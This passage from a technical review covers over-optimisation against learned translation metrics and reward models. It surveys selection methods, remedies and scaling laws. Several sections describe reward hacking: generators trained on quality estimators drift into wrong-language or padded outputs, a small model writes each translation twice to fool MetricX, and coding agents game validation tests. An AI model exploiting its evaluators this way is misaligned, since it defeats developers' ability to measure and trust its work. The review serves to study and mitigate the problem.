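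Coverage overstates how well unguided sampling would work in practice, because a real system must return one answer and would need a scorer to pick it from the 32. Guided search also produces less varied solutions, since several may share the same opening, and this lowers coverage even if the scorer is good. A better test of over-optimisation keeps the number of final solutions at eight and lets the scorer choose among more candidates at each step. In that test, coverage did not improve and in some cases fell.

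*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search does much worse than sampling even though the prefix values are exact, so errors in the scores are not the only reason for such failures. In one example, the scorer correctly predicts the average reward of each prefix's completions, but beam search still discards the opening of the best text unless the beam's width grows exponentially with the text's length. A more accurate estimator would not prevent this, because the opening with the best completion may not have the highest average.

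Searching for high scores can also exploit errors in a score that doesn't come from a learned model. *SpecBench* (2026) studied coding agents that searched for programs that pass validation tests. Longer searches did not reliably reduce reward hacking, and the most severe cases often got worse.

### Choosing translations with a metric

Translation researchers have mostly studied selection among finished outputs. One common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Amrhein and Sennrich used to expose COMET's weakness on numbers. It chooses the sampled translation that a metric *u* scores highest on average, with the samples themselves as references:

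$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_i, y_j)$$

This lets a system use reference-based metrics without references, but the number of pairs to score grows with the square of *n*. For 128 candidates, the metric has to score 16,384 pairs, while a quality estimator would score 128 translations.

Pombal and colleagues applied the method to 20 English–Chinese candidate translations per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

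| How the system chose the translation | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| Best average chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| Best average COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| Best average BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEURT slightly. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET. These disagreements alone do not prove that the translations became worse. chrF compares characters with a single reference, so it also penalises good translations that use different words. In the other three language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested, the neural metrics agreed with one another.

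Pombal and colleagues compared two strong systems, GPT-4 and a Tower system that had chosen its translations with COMET, on English–Chinese translations from the 2024 WMT evaluation. They measured each system's lead over four systems that had not used COMET. For the same lead in human scores, the Tower system tended to have a larger lead in COMET than GPT-4 did. In the official evaluation, the Tower system ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not in every pair by human judgement.

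### Why a related metric is a poor check

Researchers often try to avoid metric interference by evaluating outputs with a different metric from the one used to choose them. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In this section's first example, half of the variance in the scores came from error. Suppose half of that error is shared with a second metric, because both learned from similar data, and the rest is independent. If the first metric is used to pick the best of 25 outputs, the winner's expected score is 2.78 on the first metric and 0.75 × 2.78 = 2.08 on the second. Its expected true quality is 1.39, so the second metric overstates quality by half as much as the first, whereas a metric with fully independent errors would be right on average.

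Most neural translation metrics have similar designs and training data. In Pombal and colleagues' data, COMET and BLEURT have a segment-level correlation of 0.75. Choosing translations by their BLEURT scores also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing by COMET itself did.

Kovacs and colleagues used the estimator version of MetricX to choose among 128 translations. Six other neural metrics scored the chosen translations higher than greedy ones, but human raters considered them worse. One of their examples is a Chinese message in which someone asks whether an order has shipped and the seller answers that it has not and will go out in the afternoon. A fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock yet scored higher than the greedy translation on MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, but lower on CometKiwi and COMET.

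### When selection did improve translations

Kovacs and colleagues cite three earlier human evaluations, including one by Tomani and colleagues, in which raters preferred translations chosen by a single metric to greedy ones. They suggest that choosing by metric helped mainly by making translations more fluent, and that modern language models no longer need this help. In their own study, raters even preferred the greedy translations to the human references in all six language pairs.

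Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) took selection much further in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, using CometKiwi to choose the best of up to 1,024 translations. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each model from 0 to 100. The human references averaged 73.5.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
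| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.7 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

These large gains show that a single estimator can remain useful under strong selection, and they fit the idea that better generators have less to gain. But the baseline is a random sample, whereas Kovacs and colleagues compared against greedy decoding, which avoids many of the unlucky word choices that random sampling makes. Part of the gain in the table may come from avoiding such choices. The annotators also rated only the two extremes, so quality could have peaked somewhere in between.

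The results for English–Icelandic were much worse. All the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, but BLEU and chrF++ fell considerably for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that many of the chosen translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which the neural metrics failed to penalise. No humans evaluated the Icelandic translations, but a translation that switches into Chinese is plainly bad. Selection therefore seems most dangerous when the generator produces many strange outputs and the estimator had little training data in the language. Weak generators also have the most to gain from selection.

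### Choosing less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate number of candidates. In the example with the rare fault, 60 candidates gave a better result than 1,000 and took much less compute. Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the *n* candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is the score. A *λ* of 0 makes every candidate equally likely, and a very large *λ* gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. When scores are evenly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution that balances reward against KL divergence exactly.

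All of these need a suitable strength. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a set of outputs with both estimated and true scores. For best-of-n, it looks for the *n* at which the derivative of expected quality is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The method assumes a single turning point. In the earlier example, which has two, it could return the low point at 45 candidates.

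Converting scores to percentiles first, as HedgeTune does, is important for soft best-of-n. With the raw scores in the rare-fault example, *λ* = 1 and 1,000 candidates, an output that scores 10 would still be selected about 89% of the time when present. In a simulation where the reward model scored only the top 5% of outputs wrongly, Khalaf and colleagues' tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

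On real data, limiting the number of candidates helped mainly in a few cases. Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half of their data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points over all 65 combinations, but by 9.2 points in the six with unreliable top scores. A soft method based on ranks did about as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their new measure of the highest scores at predicting where a limit would help, so standard benchmarks can help predict this.

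The main cost is obtaining the true scores. A program can check mathematics and code cheaply, but a translation developer would have to pay people to rate outputs, including enough of the rare high-scoring ones to detect a problem among them.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If an estimator is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from, a system can lower the scores of such outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. It does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

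$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

*T* is the reward model's representation and *P* is the small network's prediction. The network learned from a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It then helped choose among up to 512 answers on three test sets. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

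| Method | GSM8K, best *n* | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best *n* | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best *n* | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model there made results worse. The penalty adds about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time, and the small network needs no human labels.

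Part of the improvement comes from format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For a different question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. A translation with the wrong year looks as ordinary as the right one, so a penalty for unfamiliarity would probably miss it, though it might catch an Icelandic sentence that switches into Chinese. The penalty can also reject good outputs just because they are unusual.

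Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that limits how far the whole distribution of chosen outputs can move from the generator's own distribution. The earlier method also prevents the decline, but it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* because it restricts all unusual outputs equally.

### Combining several metrics

Averaging metrics helps when their errors differ. In the first example, adding a second metric with an independent error of the same size would raise the expected quality of the best of 25 from 1.39 to 1.60. Averaging would also reduce the score of an output with the rare fault. If its quality were −3, the second metric would give it about −3, so its average score would be about 3.5 instead of 10. That is below the average score of about 4.0 for the best of 1,000 ordinary outputs.

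Kovacs and colleagues tested this with professional raters. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the translation with the best average rank. The most successful combination used both neural and word-matching metrics. Raters judged its translations significantly better than greedy ones across the six language pairs combined, and it was the best tested system in every pair except English–Hindi. No single metric produced a general improvement. This is the strongest evidence in translation for any of the remedies, although only one person rated each translation.

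The method requires considerable computation because every reference-based metric has to compare all pairs of candidates. Quality estimators can first reduce the 128 candidates to 32. If the system then compares only those 32 with one another, each metric scores 1,024 pairs instead of 16,384, which is still far too slow for use at every step of a search. Combining metrics also does not protect against errors they all share, such as overlooking mixed languages, and it leaves fewer independent metrics for evaluating the result.

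### Correcting the evaluation

Pombal and colleagues try to correct the distorted scores without changing the translations. Their method, MintAdjust, is trained on translations that COMET did not help to choose, and learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. For a system that did use COMET, the prediction replaces the actual COMET score. If the actual score is unusually high compared with the other metrics, the prediction will be lower than the actual score.

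They tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, measuring how well a metric agrees with human judgements about which of two systems is better (1 is perfect agreement). Every comparison included the Tower system that had chosen translations with COMET.

| Evaluation score | All systems | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
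| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another neural metric was no better than keeping COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations. MintAdjust improved on COMET only slightly, and only among the strongest systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems reached 0.866 over all systems. However, it was the best of many variants tried on the same test data, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data. MintAdjust needs no human ratings, but the metrics it relies on are also partly distorted, and the developer has to know which metric influenced the outputs.

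## Training the generator on the estimator, and the comparison with reward models

An estimator used as a training reward can score complete translations, so it avoids the limits on context that apply inside a decoder. The generator produces a whole translation, the estimator scores it, and training makes high-scoring translations more probable. The trained generator can then translate new text from left to right without the estimator.

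The estimator's mistakes do more lasting damage in training than in search. Search can pick a translation that the estimator overrates, but this doesn't change the generator. Rewarding that translation in training makes the generator more likely to repeat the error, and the changed generator then produces the candidates for the next round.

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault that always gets the highest score. A system that picks the best of eight outputs returns a faulty one 0.8% of the time, however many sentences it translates. Now suppose the generator also trains on the chosen outputs and learns to reproduce them perfectly. The best of eight such outputs is then the best of 64 original ones, and after *m* rounds the share of faulty outputs is

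$$1-(1-0.001)^{8^m}$$

This comes to 6% after two rounds, 40% after three and 98% after four. In real training, the model copies its examples less exactly, which slows the growth, but training can also spread a fault from one sentence to others.

### Keeping the best of eight translations

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used a procedure very close to this one:

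1. Take 1,024 source sentences. No reference translations are necessary.
2. Have the generator sample eight translations of each sentence.
3. Score all eight with a quality estimator and keep the highest-scoring one.
4. Fine-tune the generator on the 1,024 translations kept, as if they were correct, and start again with the new generator.

Training ran for 10 rounds with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model. Both models had already received ordinary training on translated text.

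One of their examples is a Chinese heading that means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". The estimator, COMET-QE-DA, gave this translation 2.84 and gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. If these were the candidates, step 3 would keep the version with the invented rules, and step 4 would train the generator to add such material.

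Translations of abnormal length or in the wrong language were rare for much of training, then increased sharply. The damage was greatest when NLLB translated between English, Ukrainian and Czech. The table gives the results before training, after training on the estimator alone, and after training with two added rules.

| Direction | BLEURT: before | Estimator only | With rules | COMET: before | Estimator only | With rules |
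|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

With the estimator alone as the reward, average BLEURT fell by 18 points while average COMET rose by 2.4. Most of the rise in COMET came from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. He and colleagues found many outputs in the wrong language and suggest that COMET did not penalise them because it is similar to the estimator. Average chrF also fell, from 39.5 to 20.7, so the drop in BLEURT is more believable than the rise in COMET. English–Ukrainian improved in the same training run, so a developer who checked only that direction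 would have missed the problem.

Training on the estimator alone often worked. He and colleagues tried three estimators with two generators and two groups of languages, and BLEURT ended higher than it began in eight of the 12 combinations. On the Ukrainian and Czech data, LLaMA improved from 58.6 to 69.6. The count of eight may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used results on development data to choose which round's generator to test, which can hide a later decline.

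### What two simple rules can catch

To fix this, He et al. rejected a candidate if a language identifier detected the wrong language or if the ratio of its length to the source's was unusual. They defined the normal range narrowly, as the most common half of the ratios in their training translations. The rule rejects many good translations too, but this does little harm with eight candidates. If all eight were good and each passed half the time, independently, all eight would be rejected for only 0.4% of sentences.

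The rules raised the average BLEURT score in the worst-affected group to 65.9, above its starting point. Professional translators also compared LLaMA's translations into Chinese and English before and after training with the rules. They judged the new translations better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. LLaMA had not collapsed in these languages, so the human evaluation does not directly test whether the rules fix a collapse.

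Fluent made-up text of normal length in the right language passes both rules, as does a translation with a wrong year or name. Language identifiers are also unreliable for languages with very little written material. In one of the 12 combinations, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect that the estimator was rewarding some other kind of error there.

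### A large fall in BLEU without a clear fall in quality

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT, a learned score similar to a quality estimator except that it needs a reference translation. For each source sentence, they produced ten candidates with beam search and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score to the one with the lowest.

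On Japanese–English scientific text, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowd workers compared the new translations with the old ones for 50 sentences in each of three language pairs. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which a majority preferred the new or the old translation. The rest were ties.

| Language pair | Accuracy of meaning: new, old | Fluency: new, old | Completeness: new, old |
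|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 21, 19 | 17, 20 | 23, 12 |
| Russian–English | 26, 19 | 22, 22 | 25, 18 |
| Japanese–English | 26, 29 | 24, 22 | 22, 20 |

Only completeness improved in all three language pairs. With 50 sentences, a difference of two or three percentage points is about one sentence, so the Japanese–English results show neither an improvement nor a decline. The workers also did not have to know the source language, so they judged mainly by comparison with a reference.

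Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse, so much of the fall in BLEU may reflect different wording. They also noticed that BLEURT could give very different scores to two translations that differed only in which wrong surname they used.

Yan and colleagues trained on the same metric, but their universal translation, a hotel review, appeared when translating into German. Neither they nor Shu and colleagues, whose models all translated into English, found universal translations in English. Whether training reveals a fault therefore depends on the generator and language as well as the metric.

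### How recent translation systems fail

*RIVAL* (2025) lists several translation systems from 2025 that train on metrics, including one that combines a metric with fixed rules and one that uses xCOMET to give each token its own reward. Many systems now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator samples a group of translations of one source, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. The size of the push for translation *i* is

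$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation lets eight translations with nearly equal scores influence training as much as eight with very different scores. This is useful when the small differences reflect quality, but it also strengthens the estimator's small, arbitrary preferences.

*Mending the Holes* gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. The researchers trained LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, using MetricX without references, then added a language check and a measure of how well the translation's words match the source's. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages. This version of xCOMET gives its lowest score to any output in the wrong language.

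| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Human references averaged 62.04 tokens. Training on MetricX alone ruined the system despite a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The language check fixed the most obvious problem, but the translations still contained additions. They scored slightly higher on xCOMET than translations from the full method, but much lower on BLEU. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have chosen the version that adds material.

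A model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice. When MetricX uses a reference, the reference follows the translation in the same input, so MetricX treated the second copy as a reference and gave a high score. The larger models never did this.

The safeguards also need careful design and tuning. The word-matching score is an F1 score, so both added and omitted words lower it. But a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, and rewarding such matches can lead to sentences in mixed languages. The researchers therefore remove passages in another language before calculating the score. Raising the weight of word matching from 0 to 20 increased BLEU on development data from 12.88 to 19.71, while a weight of 25 lowered it to 16.66. Comparing the weights by BLEU required reference translations, although the training used none.

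Human judges preferred the final system to the original for both language pairs tested. They rated the new translation better in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and worse in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

### Using several rewards at once

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, avoided a general collapse with a simpler combination. They trained two sizes of NLLB on about 1,000 English sentences, using as the reward the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning. They trained only a small set of added weights and penalised KL divergence. chrF++ rose for all 13 target languages at both sizes, by up to 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese.

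The results were good except for Yoruba. With the larger generator, chrF++ rose by only 0.12 points and COMET fell by 0.006, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. Before training, they had found CometKiwi worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations. chrF++ is a better check than COMET, which belongs to the same family of models as CometKiwi, although they describe it as independent of the reward.

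The two rewards might not prevent the failures in *Mending the Holes*. LaBSE compares the translation with the source, so an untranslated copy of the source would get a perfect similarity score. The training did not lead to widespread copying, perhaps because it was short and changed few weights.

The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, trained Google's open translation models with a broader mixture of rewards, combining MetricX with a model that marks individual errors, a model that marks unnatural phrases, a general reward model, and chrF, which compares characters with those in a reference translation. The references came from Gemini, Google's general language model, and MetricX chose each one from 128 candidates, so the chrF reward also depended partly on MetricX.

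Automatic scores improved for all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators marked errors in ten pairs, and in seven of them the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, made clearly fewer or less serious errors than the original Gemma 3. For English–German, the automatic error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 on one test set, but the human error score on another was 2.3, compared with 2.2 for Gemma 3. The human score for Czech–German was also about the same as before.

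Human evaluators' error score for Japanese–English rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because of mistranslated names, although other kinds of errors decreased. This resembles the weakness with names that Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET. The comparison can't establish that the rewards caused the problem, because the models also had ordinary training on new translations before reinforcement learning. But it does show that a model trained on an average of five rewards, most of them learned, can still make serious errors that human evaluators notice.

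### A larger reward model in place of people

Developers of general language models face the same problem with reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job, but that researchers in the two fields work separately and repeat each other's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout training would require too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. The gold model determined which reply was better in pairs of replies from a language model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised the language model's replies for the proxy's score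 and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions. The gold score rose and then fell, following one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the methods, but in both, *α* describes the initial benefit and *β* describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose formulas that fitted the data. They tested the best-of-n formula by extending the experiment from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

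Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best amount of optimisation:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-n, the whole gain is lost at twice the distance where quality peaks, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 1,000 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion, far more than anyone would generate for reranking. Training can reach that much optimisation, however. The idealised training loop at the start of this section multiplies the effective number of candidates by eight each round, so it passes 50 billion in 12 rounds.

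With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at *e* times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that peak. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the replies and to damage them, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

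A larger reward model or more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy because its replies were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty for KL divergence during training. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, it helps explain why a weak penalty in *Mending the Holes* did not stop the generator from learning to use the wrong language.

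Periodically training a new reward model on fresh judgements should do more. If a developer divides the distance *d* into *k* equal stages, and the constants stay the same in each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The extra term, *βd* ln *k*, is the expected benefit. This is a prediction from the curve, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

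### What later experiments added

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A formula quadratic in *d*, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

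Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of *σ*. They show that optimisation with a KL divergence of at most *K* can raise the average quality by no more than

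$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit applies even to a perfect reward model, so the gain grows at most with the square root of the divergence.

Limited data adds a second ceiling. A set of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different replies, and in this model it reveals nothing about any others. If a share *p* of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

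$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every reply is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests optimising until *K* is about as large as the logarithm of *pM*. Optimising further would require information that the comparisons do not contain.

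Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score achieved with best-of-n closely followed the square root of ln *M*, with an *R*² of 0.992. The square root of *M* fitted much worse, at 0.803. But ln *M* fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so for this proxy the experiment shows that returns diminish strongly without establishing the exact formula. For the larger proxies, the square root of ln *M* fitted significantly better than ln *M*.

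The theory predicts a ceiling on quality but does not explain why quality then falls. If the reward model made the best possible use of the comparisons, quality would level off. Quality falls only if the reward model confidently gives high scores to bad replies it has little data on. Real reward models also generalise from one reply to others, which the theory's assumption of independence excludes.

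### Comparing translation with general language models

The table compares Logacheva's estimator inside a phrase-based decoder with the two experiments that best represent training on an estimator and optimising against a reward model.

| | Logacheva's decoder feature | He and colleagues' training | Gao and colleagues' reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score learned from | Words marked OK or BAD | Human ratings of translations | A larger reward model's choices between two replies |
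| Text available to it | The source and the output so far, with little left context | The source and the complete translation | The prompt and the complete reply |
| How often it acts | Each time the decoder adds a phrase | On eight translations per source in each training round | On each candidate in best-of-n, or each reply sampled in training |
| What holds the generator back | The phrase table, other features and a tuned weight | A small number of rounds, and later two rules | The number of candidates or training steps, sometimes with a KL penalty |
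| How researchers detect a decline | Metrics that use human references | Metrics that use references, and some human comparisons | The gold model's score |

He and colleagues' experiment is the closer match to reward models. In both cases, a fixed, learned model scores complete texts, the generator is trained to increase that score, and a separate measure of quality eventually falls. Whether the training data are ratings or preferences matters less, since researchers can train both quality estimators and reward models on either. *RIVAL* mentions ReMedy, a translation metric trained on pairwise preferences like a reward model.

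The shapes of the curves agree only in part. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, He and colleagues saw BLEURT rise and then fall in two of four settings, rise throughout in one, and fall from the start in the other. These match three of the patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' curves, with a positive *α*, always begin with an improvement, so they do not fit the setting where BLEURT fell from the start. He and colleagues plotted quality against reward and training rounds instead of KL divergence, so their results do not test the curves numerically.

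Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on replies from the same kind of language model that they later optimised, whereas translation researchers usually take an existing estimator trained on the output of other systems. They may also use it for languages with few human ratings. The estimator can then be unreliable even before optimisation has changed the generator, which may be why translation quality declines immediately in some experiments.

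The effect of generator size also differs. He and colleagues found that larger versions of NLLB gained more from training with the rules, whereas Gao and colleagues' larger language model gained less. This may be because the larger translation models already had better translations among their eight candidates and the estimator could identify them, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

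In translation, the source strongly limits what a good output can be. A program can check the language, compare the lengths and match the words, and a developer can test the results against human translations. A request for advice or a story has many good answers, which share few words and have no single expected length. The rules that fixed He and colleagues' training therefore have no direct equivalent for much of what a general language model writes.

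Gao and colleagues could measure "true" quality for every reply, but only because they defined it as the score of another model, the gold model. Their experiments do not include errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, or cases in which people's judgements differ from what they want. Translation researchers must rely on imperfect metrics and small human evaluations, but these can reveal errors that every learned model in the experiment misses.

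None of these measurements covers a score applied to unfinished text, so the curves can't be used to predict how quickly quality would fall in that case. Gao and colleagues mention beam search and step-by-step steering as topics for later research.

The comparison with reward models fails most clearly for Logacheva's decoder, because tuning against human references could reduce a useless estimator's weight almost to zero. In the training experiments, the estimator's score was the objective, so a useless estimator would have had as much influence as a good one.

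The phrase-based decoder also had fewer ways to exploit the estimator. It could only combine phrases from its table and had to translate each source word once, so it could not switch to German or add a list of drinking rules.

Tuned weights still give only partial protection. They depend on the average result over the tuning sentences, so a rare fault absent from those sentences does not affect the weights. Tuning can also favour whatever its own metric overrates. Neural training could use a similar method, and the choice of the word-matching weight in *Mending the Holes* comes close to it. But there the developer adjusts the reward between training runs, and the generator can still find new faults within each run.
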